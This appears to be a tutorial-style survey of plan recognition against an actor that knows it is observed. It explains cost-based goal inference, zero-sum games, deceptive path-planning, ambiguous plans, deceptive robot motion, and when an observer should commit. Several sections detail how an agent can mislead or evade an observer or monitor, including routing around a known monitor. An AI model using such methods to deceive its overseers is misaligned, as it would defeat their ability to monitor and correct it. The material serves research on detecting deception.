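# Plan recognition as a game against an agent that knows it is being observed

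## What changes when the observed agent knows it is watched?

In plan recognition, an observer infers what an agent, called the actor, is trying to do from its actions. The observer looks for the goal behind a sequence of actions, and usually also for the plan, which is the sequence of steps or the route that connects the actions to the goal. Goal recognition means finding only the goal. For example, a help system does this when it guesses what a user wants from a few typed commands, and a security team does it when it reads network logs after a break-in to infer the intruder's goal.

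Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson defined the plan recognition problem in 1978, and teachers still use their wording, as in the *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026). The observer's inputs have changed little since. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, by Meneguzzi and Pereira, defines them as a set of candidate goals, a model of how the environment works, and a sequence of observations. The model is usually either a plan library or a planning model, and Pereira compares the two in *Goal Recognition Over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020). A plan library lists the recipes for each goal in advance, which makes recognition fast, but writing the library takes time and expertise. A planning model describes only what each action requires and changes, and a planning program computes the possible plans from it.

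*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) uses a small plan library with four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbery consists of getting a gun and going to a bank. An observer who sees somebody get a gun concludes that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank, because no other plan in the library has that step. If the person then goes to a bank, that still doesn't prove robbery, since they could be getting the gun to hunt and visiting the bank to cash a check. Kautz adds the assumption that the observations belong to as few separate plans as possible, which lets the observer deduce robbery.

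It is sensible to assume that a person is following as few plans as possible when that person is not thinking about the observer. A robber who knows the observer uses this rule can defeat it by also taking a walk in the woods. The observer must then explain why the robber got a gun, went to the bank and walked in the woods, and no single plan covers all three actions. Hunting and cashing a check would explain them, but so would robbery and a hike, and each explanation uses two plans.

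### Keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition

These situations are usually classified by the actor's attitude to the observer, an approach that goes back to research on dialogue. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the fact that people who question a computer expect it to respond to goals they have not stated. Kautz credits the same three researchers, in work from 1981, with the terms "intended" and "keyhole". In intended recognition, the actor deliberately behaves in a way the observer can interpret, as a speaker does. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, like a person seen through a keyhole.

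Adversarial recognition is the case where the actor knows that somebody is watching and tries to hide its goal or plan. The word needs some care, because authors also use it for any actor whose goals oppose the observer's, whether or not that actor reacts to being watched. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, use it in this looser way and say plainly that their adversary either does not know about the observer or does not care. (To add to the confusion, they call it "intended recognition" when an adversary adapts to being watched, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means in dialogue research.)

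Malicious plans are rare, so a recognizer that reports the likeliest explanation will keep reporting innocent ones. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka instead rank explanations by expected cost to the observer. Suppose, for illustration, that a string of commands has a 2% chance of being an attempt to bring down the system, at a cost of 1,000, and a 98% chance of being routine work that costs 1 to investigate. The attack ranks first, with an expected cost of 20 against 0.98. But the 2% still comes from a model of an agent that behaves the same way whether or not it is watched.

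### A posterior built from path costs

That kind of model is easiest to see in recognition by planning, for which Ramírez and Geffner supplied the standard formulation. The observer compares what the actor has done with the cheapest way of reaching each candidate goal. In one simple version, each goal *g* gets the weight

weight(*g*) = P(*g*) × exp(−[*c* + *d*(*s*, *g*) − *d*(*s*₀, *g*)])

Here P(*g*) is the prior, the observer's probability for goal *g* before it sees any actions. The cost of the actor's steps so far is *c*, and the lowest cost of reaching *g* is *d*(*s*, *g*) from its current position *s* and *d*(*s*₀, *g*) from its starting point *s*₀. The bracket is therefore the detour, the cost that the actor's steps so far have added to its shortest possible journey if *g* is its goal. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the posterior, the observer's probabilities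 after seeing the actions.

On a street grid, goal A is five blocks east and five north of the start, and goal B is five blocks west and five north, so both are 10 steps away. The actor walks three blocks north and one east. It has taken 4 steps and has 6 left to A or 8 to B, so its detour is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 if it is going to A and 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 if it is going to B. With equal priors and each goal weighted by exp(−detour), the weights are 1 for A and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for B, which gives a posterior of about 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

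These figures depend on the assumed prior and on how heavily the formula penalizes detours. If the observer had started with a prior of 0.2 for A, the same four steps would bring it only to 0.65. The formula also assumes that one step of detour adds one unit of implausibility. With the original prior, halving that rate to describe an actor who wanders more lowers the posterior for A to 0.73, and doubling it raises the posterior to 0.98.

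The exponential formula assumes that the actor ignores the observer. Bayes' rule requires the probability that an actor heading to B would take these four steps, and the formula calculates it from distance alone. It leaves out what the observer will believe after seeing the steps and what the observer might then do. It describes an actor who, apart from random lapses, cares only about walking less. Deceptive routes exploit this omission, because an actor bound for B may accept two extra steps if it gains from looking as if it were bound for A. The 0.12 is then wrong, and collecting more observations of the same sort need not correct it.

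*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) also explicitly assumes that the actor's behavior does not depend on the observer's position or actions, and leaves actors that do react for future research. Its observer can move around and choose where to look. In tests on a grid, jointly tracking the actor's position and goal did much better than passive recognition. In the paper's motivating example, the observer may place one monitor on the map. The best cell is one that the actor would cross on the way to the green goal but not on the way to the purple one, because detecting nothing there is evidence for purple. But an actor who knows where the monitor is can walk around it on the way to green, so detecting nothing is then much weaker evidence for purple.

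Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, make the actor strategic rather than the observer. The actor plans its moves around what the observer will believe. The naive observer assumes the actor follows a "softmax" policy, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value for reaching the goal, and updates its belief using Bayes' rule. In one of their mazes, the observer can see only a single row of cells, and the actor wants its goal to be clear. The actor returns to the same visible cell several times before walking on, because each reappearance strengthens the observer's belief in the true goal. On a score that combines penalties for movement and for the observer's uncertainty, this actor got −3.59, against −4.12 for one that took the optimal route and ignored the observer.

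That actor was trying to help, but the same method could serve an actor that wants to hide. Lepers and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, where they warn that the belief calculation requires an observer who does not suspect a trick. They write that dropping this requirement would typically call for a game-theoretic setting, which they leave out of scope.

### Missing observations as accidents

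Computer security researchers had to deal with hostile agents early on. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) used a hacker as their example and dropped the assumption that the observer sees every action. Their plan library has three goals. Theft takes five steps: scan the system, break in, gain administrator rights, steal the data, and delete the event logs to clean up. Vandalism takes four: scan, break in, deface a web page, and clean up. Gathering information requires only the scan.

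The recognizer adds hypothetical unseen actions to the ones it has observed and keeps every completed sequence that respects the order in the plan library. Two kinds of evidence narrow the search. The first is an action that requires an earlier step the observer didn't see. If someone gains administrator rights and the observer saw no break-in, a break-in must have occurred. The second is an effect whose cause the observer didn't see. For example, the observer may not see someone delete a log but can easily notice that the log is missing.

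Geib and Goldman work through a case in which the observer sees a break-in and then finds the logs gone, and the hacker may have taken at most three unseen steps. Two of these must have happened, a scan before the break-in and the cleaning that removed the logs. Allowing for one more, the program finds nine possible sequences. One has no further hidden step and fits either theft or vandalism. Four include a second scan, which suggests two goals at once. Two fit only theft and two fit only vandalism. Theft and vandalism come out equally likely, and a combination of goals is much less likely.

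Geib and Goldman's method tracks unseen steps carefully, but its hacker does not decide what to hide. They set a fixed limit on the number of unseen steps and suggest that this could be refined with a fixed chance of escaping notice for each type of action (a port scan is easier to hide than an attack that shuts a machine down). Both approaches treat a missing observation as a sensor failure. With a limit of two hidden steps, an observer who sees only a break-in can rule out that the data has already been stolen, because stealing is the fourth step and at most three have happened. A hacker who knows the limit and manages to hide three steps has the data while the observer is still certain that it is safe.

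Geib and Goldman also assume that every report is true and in the right order. They concede that this is doubtful in hostile settings, and propose adding a standard model of noisy observations. But a hostile actor wants the observer to make particular mistakes, which such a model doesn't account for.

### The tools of game theory

In a game, both sides choose, each aware that the other is choosing too. The smallest useful example has two places, A and B. The actor goes to one of them and the observer, who cannot see which, guards one. If the observer guards the place the actor visits, it loses nothing. Otherwise it loses 3 if the actor visits A and 1 if the actor visits B. The actor gains whatever the observer loses, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the observer's payoffs.

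| | Actor goes to A | Actor goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Observer guards A | 0 | −1 |
| Observer guards B | −3 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opposing strategy. Suppose the observer believes, perhaps from past visits, that the actor goes to each place half the time. The observer then expects to lose 0.5 on average by guarding A and 1.5 by guarding B, so its best response is always to guard A. An actor who knows this goes to B every time, and the observer loses 1, twice what it expected.

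The observer does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If it guards A with probability *q*, an actor going to A gains 3(1 − *q*) on average and an actor going to B gains *q*. At *q* = 3/4, the actor gains 0.75 on average either way. So the observer's guaranteed value (also called its maxmin or security value) is −0.75, the highest expected payoff it can secure whatever the actor does. Always guarding A guarantees only −1, and always guarding B only −3.

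The actor can make the same calculation. If it goes to A with probability 1/4, the observer loses 0.75 on average whichever place it guards, so the actor guarantees itself an average gain of 0.75. Neither side can now do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The actor visits A, the more valuable place, only one time in four because the guard is usually there.

It is no coincidence that the two guarantees meet at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do so in every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options:

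max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are the mixed strategies of the observer and the actor, and *u* is the observer's expected payoff. This is the minimax theorem. For recognition, it means in practice that the observer can publish its method. The actor gains nothing from knowing that the guard stands at A three times in four, as long as it does not know where the guard is today.

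The guaranteed strategy can lose more than necessary when the actor isn't playing the worst case. Against an actor who goes to each place half the time, guarding A three times in four still loses 0.75, while always guarding A would lose 0.5. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the same trade-off in the history of game-playing programs. Minimax play prepares for a worst-case opponent, but researchers noticed that real players have weaknesses, which a program with a good model of them can exploit for better results. The paper also points out that a model which expects the other agent always to do the same thing in the same situation cannot represent deliberate randomizing, which is what the actor does here.

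So far the observer has had nothing to infer. To model recognition, we give the actor a private type, which is information that only the actor holds. Here, the type is the actor's true goal. In the street grid, both places are now worth 1, and the actor's goal is A or B with equal probability. The actor's opening move is to head east or west. The observer sees this move and then guards one place. A strategy for the actor now gives the probability of each opening move for each type.

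Let *a* be the probability that an actor heading for A moves east first, and *b* the probability that an actor heading for B does. After a first move east, the observer's posterior probability of A is *a* / (*a* + *b*) by Bayes' rule. The cost-based formula is the same expression with *b*/*a* fixed at 0.135, whereas in the game the actor chooses this ratio. Honest actors (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) reveal their goal with their first move, while actors who move east equally often whatever their goal leave the observer at 50:50.

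Now suppose a misleading opening reduces the actor's payoff by 0.2 and raises the observer's by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. If the observer guards the place the opening points to with probability *r*, an honest opening earns the actor 1 − *r* and a misleading one earns *r* − 0.2. These are equal at *r* = 0.6, where both earn 0.4. In one equilibrium, the actor misleads half the time, so the observer learns nothing from the opening and its posterior favors neither place. The observer still guards the place the opening points to 60% of the time, because this rate keeps misleading openings from earning the actor more than honest ones.

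It is artificial to count the actor's detour as the observer's gain, since a burglar's detour doesn't help the householder. If the observer cares only about guarding the right place, the same pair of strategies is still an equilibrium, and the observer loses 0.5 on average. But the observer's 60% rule no longer guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, because an actor who misleads every time, despite the detour, makes the observer lose 0.6. An observer who ignores the opening and tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average against any actor.

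## How can an agent mislead an observer whose method it knows?

An actor that knows the observer's rule can work out what the observer will believe at each point along each route, and pick the route that produces the beliefs the actor wants. Researchers call this deceptive planning, or deceptive path-planning when the plan is a route. Only the actor is strategic, since the observer keeps to its rule and doesn't suspect that anyone is exploiting it.

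### The last point at which a route can deceive

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an observer waits to learn which one so it can send an assassin there. The convoy can hide its true goal by moving in a way that fits several places equally well. It can also show a false goal by moving as if toward a place where it does not intend to stop.

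Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the observer giving the true goal a higher probability than any other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. Every route ends with truthful steps, because the observer finally sees the actor stop at its goal. The last deceptive point comes just before this final run of truthful steps, and the actor wants it as close to the goal as possible.

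The cost-based posterior makes this point easy to find. The actor's cost so far, *c*, appears in the weight of every goal, so it cancels when the observer divides by the sum of the weights. The remaining term, *d*(*s*, *g*) − *d*(*s*₀, *g*), depends on where the actor is and where it started, but not on the route between them. The actor can therefore compute the observer's belief at every crossing on the map before it sets out. With equal priors, the observer favors the goal with the lowest difference.

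Take a true goal *g* and a false goal *g*′. Somewhere on the shortest path between them, the observer's preference flips from one to the other. If the flipping point is β steps from *g*, it is *d*(*g*, *g*′) − β steps from *g*′, and the two differences are equal there:

β − *d*(*s*₀, *g*) = *d*(*g*, *g*′) − β − *d*(*s*₀, *g*′)

Solving for β gives

β = [*d*(*g*, *g*′) + *d*(*s*₀, *g*) − *d*(*s*₀, *g*′)] / 2

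If there are several false goals, the actor uses the one with the smallest β. Every step closer to the true goal than this distance is truthful.

On the street grid, A and B are each 10 steps from the start and 10 steps from each other. For an actor going to B, β = (10 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 5, so the actor can keep the observer from favoring B until it is five steps from B. If the other candidate goal were four blocks west and six north of the start, only two steps from B, β would be 1 and the actor could do this until it was one step from B.

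The actor can show a false goal by walking to A and then on to B, its true goal, which takes 20 steps. Or it can hide its true goal by walking five blocks north and then five west, which takes 10 steps, the same as a route with no deception. Both routes have the same last deceptive point, the crossing five blocks north of the start. Walking to A fools the observer for longer, but it gets the actor no closer to B before the deception ends.

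Because real maps have obstacles, the shortest route to the flipping point may include truthful steps. Masters and Sardina therefore tested two refinements. One steers the route search toward the false goal whenever there is a choice, and the other removes every truthful step from the search. They used 50 problems on two video game maps, with three extra candidate goals in each. The table gives the average length of each kind of route and the share of routes still deceptive at various stages of the journey to the radius within which deception is impossible.

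| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Via the false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Via the flipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Same, steered toward the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Same, truthful crossings removed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fully deceptive routes were 15% longer than the shortest path, while routes through the false goal were 74% longer. But the observer in these tests used the rule that the routes were designed to beat, so the 100% figures show little more than that the method works as designed.

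The actor must also know the observer's prior. Suppose the observer's prior for B is 0.8. If the actor walks straight north, the probability of B stays at 0.8 and every step is truthful. To make the observer favor A, the actor must also walk one block east, which adds two steps. If the observer penalizes detours at half the rate, the actor must walk two blocks east, which adds four.

Masters and Sardina describe their observer as naive, and consider this reasonable for a first encounter. An observer that learns the actor's habits can defeat the route via the false goal. If the actor always visits the false goal first, a first step toward A means that it is going to B. The actor is then as exposed as one that walks straight to B, and takes twice as long. The route north works better against this observer, because an actor going to A would walk the same five blocks. Knowing the method doesn't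 help the observer until the actor turns. This depends on the grid's symmetry. On an irregular map, the planner may choose different routes for A and B from the start, and an observer that runs the same planner for both goals can compare them.

The last deceptive point is also useful to the observer. *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, a 2023 paper, builds on it to measure how much warning an observer gets on a given road network. The measure assumes the worst case, an actor that minimizes the time for which the observer knows its true goal, and makes no assumptions about the actor's strategy.

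### Motion that misleads people

People don't calculate posteriors, so a route that beats the formula may not fool a person. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, tested this with a robot that moves toward one of two objects. The robot assumes that a person watching it expects efficient movement, and uses the same exponential weighting to calculate how likely each object looks to that person as the movement unfolds. If *m*ₜ is the movement up to time *t*, two of the robot's strategies are

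exaggerated: maximize ∫ P(false goal | *m*ₜ) d*t*

ambiguous: minimize ∫ |P(true goal | *m*ₜ) − P(false goal | *m*ₜ)| d*t*

A program starts from the direct movement and changes it a little at a time, with a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The exaggerated movement swings toward the false goal before cutting across to the true one. The ambiguous movement stays between the two goals and turns toward the true one at the end. A third strategy, switching, heads toward each goal in turn.

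When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to draw deceptive movements, 67% of the drawings exaggerated and only about 5% were ambiguous. The model explains this preference, because exaggeration makes the observer confidently wrong while ambiguity only makes it unsure. In a test with 313 online participants, exaggeration misled people the most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many who saw the ambiguous movement were sure the robot was heading for one side, although it was going straight up the middle.

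Participants in these studies met the robot once. To see what happens over time, Dragan and colleagues showed 51 people six movements each and revealed the true goal after each guess. They treated the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the robot points to the true or the false goal and the person trusts or distrusts it. In equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. One group saw only exaggerated movements and another saw only ambiguous ones. For the third group, the robot exaggerated in the first round and then followed this equilibrium strategy.

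In the first round, exaggeration fooled everybody and ambiguity fooled about 40% of people. By the sixth round, ambiguity was significantly better than exaggeration at misleading people. With only two goals, a person who notices that the robot always points to the wrong one can pick the other. The mixed strategy misled people more often overall than either of the others, but part of its lead came from luck. Its random choices produced deceptive movements in four of the six rounds (1, 2, 4 and 6), so a person who always trusted the robot would have been wrong in those rounds. Dragan and colleagues expect the lead over ambiguity to disappear over a much longer series.

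A robot can also lose people's trust by deceiving them. In another of the studies, 12 people played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot arm was reaching for. After the robot had tricked them once, they rated it a better opponent but less trustworthy. Five of the 12 did not think the deception was intentional, and some attributed the odd movement to the way the arm worked.

### Hiding among *k* goals

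In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) model an observer who cannot always tell the actor's actions apart, because several actions can produce the same observation. After the actor finishes, the observer gets the whole sequence of observations and works out the set of all states consistent with it. A plan is *k*-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and leaves at least *k* candidate goals possible in this set. To find such a plan, the planner picks *k* − 1 false goals and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the true goal while keeping the false ones possible in the observer's set. If the search fails, it tries a different combination of false goals.

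In one example, four blocks stand in a tower, with B on C, C on A and A on D. The actor wants A on B. The observer can tell whether the actor is lifting a block or putting one down, and whether the table is involved, but not which block it is. The shortest plan takes six actions. The 3-ambiguous plan takes 12, because after placing A on B the actor picks up and puts down other blocks until the observations also fit the two false goals, B on C and D on C. In tests on 35 problems from three standard planning domains, with *k* = 5, the planner averaged 32 to 56 seconds, depending on the domain.

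Kulkarni and colleagues also demonstrated the idea with a robot in a kitchen. The robot asks a person to stir, and while the person is distracted, it takes an unlabeled container of sugar and pours it in. The person learns only that the robot added an ingredient, which could be salt or sugar. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that a goal is easier to hide when the observer's sensor is coarse, and can be impossible to hide when it is fine-grained.

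An actor may want to hide its goal from an enemy while showing it to a friend. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that delivers two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and only the friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend can only narrow the six possible pairs to four. If it loads both packages from A, the friend knows the exact pair, while all six remain possible for the enemy.

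A plan's score is the number of goals the enemy still considers possible minus the number the friend still considers possible, divided by one less than the number of candidate goals. The two plans score (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4 and (6 − 1) / 5 = 1. In three of the harder test domains, average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. The friend's advantage comes entirely from the difference between the two sensors, and an enemy who obtains the database learns as much as the friend.

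The 2019 paper also states the guarantee as a probability. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, and the plan leaves at least *k* goals open to the enemy and at most *j* to the friend, the enemy identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/*k* and the friend with probability at least 1/*j*. Equal priors aren't enough to guarantee the enemy's limit, because some of the goals that remain possible may be implausible given the plan. In the tower example, block B is already on C at the start. An observer who knows this would give the goal of having B on C a much lower probability than 1/3, because an actor with that goal is unlikely to take 12 actions to achieve it.

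An observer who knows the planner can do even better by running it once for each candidate goal and discarding the goals whose output doesn't match the observations. If only one goal matches, a 5-ambiguous plan reveals as much as an honest one. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper that their method assumes the observer has no access to how the plan is computed, and suggest adding random noise to the search. Noise restores the 1/*k* limit only if the planner would produce the observed sequence equally often for each of the *k* goals. The agent can also follow the same plan whatever its true goal, and diverge only at the last possible moment. Until then, the plan stays ambiguous even to an observer who knows the method, for the same reason as the walk north.

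### Plans that are not routes

Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, extend deception to any problem that can be described to a planning program, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck and plane. They count an action as truthful if it is the first step of some optimal plan from the current situation to the true goal, and deceptive otherwise. This definition doesn't depend on any particular observer, but it treats ambiguity differently from Masters and Sardina. The walk north on the street grid contains no deceptive actions by this definition, because an observer who considers B one of two possible goals has not been misled.

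Their score divides the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that exceeds the cost of the cheapest plan. On the street grid, walking to A and then to B takes 20 steps. The five steps east are deceptive, and 10 of the 20 steps are extra, so the score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

They compare 12 methods with a baseline that first achieves the false goal closest to the true one. Four use landmarks, which are things that every plan for a goal must achieve, such as picking up the key to a locked room. The most direct of these first pursues the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the true one. The other eight methods pass through an intermediate state chosen by its distance from the candidate goals. For example, a centroid has the lowest average distance to them, and a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum distance.

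Price and colleagues tested each method against two recognition programs. Mirroring imitates the way people recognize goals, and the other program adds landmarks to Mirroring. The tests used 10 problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem. The table shows some of the results for package delivery. The last two columns give the share of the plan during which each program failed to rank the true goal first.

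| Plan | Cost | Score | Mirroring misled | Mirroring with landmarks misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 13.7 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Closest false goal first | 21.3 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| False goal with most shared landmarks first | 22.3 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Via the centroid | 16.7 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Via a minimum covering state between the true goal and the closest other goal | 16.0 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

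Across all three domains, higher-cost plans deceived more. The score can be a poor guide to how much a plan deceives, though. The centroid plan scores higher than either plan that visits a false goal, but it misled the recognition programs hardly more than the lowest-cost plan did. Because the score is a ratio, a plan can score well by deceiving a little at low cost, even if the deception is too small to change any observer's conclusion.

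How long an observer is misled also depends on its recognition program. In the grid domain, the optimal plan misled plain Mirroring for 72% of its length and the version with landmarks for 31%, though the plan was not designed to deceive. Neither program had a chance to learn how the planner behaves. An observer that knew the baseline method could rule out the first goal the actor achieves, then check which of the remaining goals have it as their closest neighbor. With three candidate goals, this may leave only one.

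### From beliefs to consequences

All of these methods optimize what the observer believes, or a measure of how misleading the actions are, but the actor usually cares about what the observer does next. The guard in the first game loses 3 if it leaves A unguarded and the actor goes there, and 1 if the same happens at B. Suppose the two places are on the street grid, and the guard uses the cost-based posterior with equal priors to choose a place when the actor has gone five blocks north. It will guard A unless its probability that the actor is going there falls below 1/4.

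An actor bound for A can hide its goal perfectly by walking straight north, but this leaves the guard at 50:50, so the guard goes to A and the actor gets nothing. If the actor instead drifts one block west on its way north, the probability of A falls to 0.12, the guard goes to B, and the actor gains 3 for two extra steps. Walking all the way to B first would convince the guard even more, but it would take 10 extra steps and lead to the same result. For an actor bound for B, the straight walk north is ideal, because a guard at 50:50 leaves B open.

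The belief alone therefore doesn't determine how much the actor should deceive. That also depends on the stakes, the penalty for each step and the guard's decision rule. Deceptive planners usually leave this choice to the user. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes an influential method by Savas and colleagues that balances a short path to the true goal against deviations toward false ones. The method uses a single linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The program can find the best route for a given balance, but it doesn't determine the balance.

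According to the 2026 paper, most optimization methods compute one fixed route for one actor on an unchanging map. Its own planner handles several actors and replans as they move. Lepers and colleagues' planner still works only against an unsuspecting observer, but *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that learns.

On the street grid, the actor's best route to A against the naive guard drifts one block west, and its best route to B goes straight north. Once the guard knows this, it can go to A whenever the actor drifts west and to B whenever the actor goes straight north, and the guard never loses anything.

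## When should an observer stop watching and act?

The guard in the last example had to choose a place when the actor had gone five blocks north, but deciding when to choose is often the hard part. With each step it spends watching, the guard learns more about the goal but has less time to get there. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) models this choice as a zero-sum game.

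The actor's goal is drawn at random, with prior probabilities that both sides know. The actor then picks a route to that goal from a list that both sides also know. The observer sees every step and, at a moment of its choosing, irreversibly commits to protecting one goal. It scores zero if it chose the wrong goal and *q*(*x*) if it chose the right one, where *q*(*x*) is the probability that protection arrives in time when the actor still has a distance *x* to travel. Bernardini and colleagues measure *x* along the actor's route, so a roundabout route gives more time to an observer that has already guessed correctly.

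Most security games reverse this order, with the defender placing its guards first and the attacker choosing a target after seeing where they are. Because the defender moves first, it has nothing to infer. Researchers have used models of this kind to plan patrols at Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston.

### Two goals and four routes

Bernardini and colleagues solve a small case by hand. The map has a start, *o*, and two equally likely goals, *d*₁ and *d*₂. The short route to *d*₁ passes through a crossing S₁, which is 1 unit from the start and 2 units from the goal. The long route covers 2 units to a crossing P, 1 more to a crossing R₁, and 1 more to *d*₁. The routes to *d*₂ have the same lengths, with the short one passing through S₂ and the long one through P and R₂. P is the only crossing on the way to both goals. The payoff for a correct choice is *q*(*x*) = *x*/4.

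The observer has three sensible moments to commit. It can guess at the start, when it knows only the priors. It can commit at the first crossing the actor reaches, where S₁ or S₂ reveals the goal and P leaves the odds at 50:50. Or it can wait until it is certain, which happens at S₁ or S₂ on a short route and at R₁ or R₂ on a long one. Waiting longer only uses up time. The table shows the observer's average payoff.

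| | Actor takes short routes | Actor takes long routes |
|---|---|---|
| Observer guesses at the start | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Observer commits at the first crossing | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Observer waits until certain | 1/2 | 1/4 |

An observer that guesses at the start is right half the time. When it is right, it earns 3/4 if the actor has 3 units to go and 1 if the actor has 4, which gives the first row. An observer that commits at S₁ is certain to be right and earns 1/2, because 2 units are left. At P, 2 units are also left, but the observer is right only half the time, so it earns 1/4 on average. If it keeps watching until R₁, it is sure of the goal but still earns only 1/4, because 1 unit is left.

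Suppose the actor takes the short routes with probability *s*. Guessing at the start earns the observer 1/2 − *s*/8, and either kind of waiting earns 1/4 + *s*/4. These are equal at *s* = 2/3, where both come to 5/12, or about 0.417. If the observer guesses at the start with probability *x*, the actor loses 1/2 − *x*/8 on short routes and 1/4 + *x*/4 on long routes, which are equal at *x* = 2/3. In equilibrium the actor takes the short routes two times in three, and the observer guesses at the start two times in three, choosing between the goals with a fair coin. The rest of the time the observer waits, and it doesn't matter which kind of waiting it chooses.

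By randomizing between guessing at the start and waiting, the observer guarantees itself a payoff of 5/12, compared with 3/8 if it always guesses at the start and 1/4 if it always waits. The actor limits the observer to 5/12 instead of 1/2. The actor can also randomize separately for each goal, since the payoff depends only on how often it uses each route.

An observer that assumes the actor doesn't care about being watched does worse than it expects. If it assumes that actors take the shortest route, it waits, expecting 1/2, but gets 1/4 once the actor switches to long routes. The result is the same if the observer allows for some detours by using the exponential rule from cost-based recognition, under which a route one unit longer than the shortest is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 times as likely. It then expects long routes 27% of the time. It values waiting at 0.43 and guessing immediately at 0.41,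 so it still always waits and still gets 1/4.

### Accuracy and payoff

Against the equilibrium actor, all three rules have the same payoff, 5/12, although their accuracy differs widely. Guessing at the start is right 50% of the time. Committing at the first crossing is right 83% of the time, because it is always right when the actor takes a short route and right half the time otherwise. Waiting until certain is always right. Guessing at the start makes up for its errors by acting earlier, when the actor has on average 3⅓ units left to travel.

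If researchers score a recognition program by the share of goals it names correctly, it would therefore look twice as good under the third rule as under the first, though it would provide the same protection. Against an actor that always takes long routes, the more accurate rule does worse, since perfect accuracy earns 1/4 and a coin toss at the start earns 1/2.

Guessing early is attractive partly because a wrong commitment leaves the observer no worse off than failing to act. In other security problems, a false alarm carries its own penalty. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) describes a zero-sum game in which a defender cannot be sure whether an intrusion is under way. The defender is rewarded for stopping an intrusion, and penalized for each time step the intruder is active and for acting when there is no intruder.

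Suppose that in the two-goal map the observer loses 1/4 for a false alarm and the actor gains that amount. Guessing at the start now earns the observer 1/4 against short routes and 3/8 against long ones, while waiting until certain still earns 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium the observer still guesses at the start two times in three, because the penalty lowers the payoff from guessing by the same amount against both kinds of route and so doesn't change the mixture that makes the actor indifferent between them. The actor now takes the short routes only one time in three, and the value of the game falls to 1/3. Once the penalty reaches 1/2, the observer has no reason to guess before it is certain.

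### How much lead time the guard needs

Bernardini and colleagues also solve the map for a second payoff function, *q*(*x*) = min(*x*/3, 1). It gives the observer full protection for committing correctly while the actor is at least 3 units away, and extra distance adds nothing. Guessing at the start yields 1/2 against both kinds of route. Waiting yields 2/3 against short routes and 1/3 against long ones.

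In equilibrium the observer always commits at the start, and the actor takes the short routes at most half the time. The long routes used to put the actor at a disadvantage because they gave an early guess more time to succeed. Now the actor can use these ambiguous routes without that disadvantage, so waiting is no longer worth the risk for the observer, and the value of the game is 1/2. The observer does not need to randomize, since always protecting *d*₁ also earns 1/2 when chance picks the goal. If the actor could choose its goal, it would always choose *d*₂ against this strategy.

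The two cases belong to one family. Let *c* be the distance at which protection becomes certain, so that *q*(*x*) = min(*x*/*c*, 1). For *c* between 3 and 4, the same calculation as before gives

probability of guessing at the start = 2 / (*c* − 1)

probability of a short route = (*c* − 2) / (*c* − 1)

The table extends this to smaller distances. Bernardini and colleagues' two cases are *c* = 4 and *c* = 3, and the other rows use the same arithmetic.

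| Distance for certain protection | Observer in equilibrium | Actor's use of short routes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Guesses at the start 67% of the time | 67% | 0.417 |
| 3.5 | Guesses at the start 80% of the time | 60% | 0.457 |
| 3 | Always guesses at the start | At most 50% | 0.5 |
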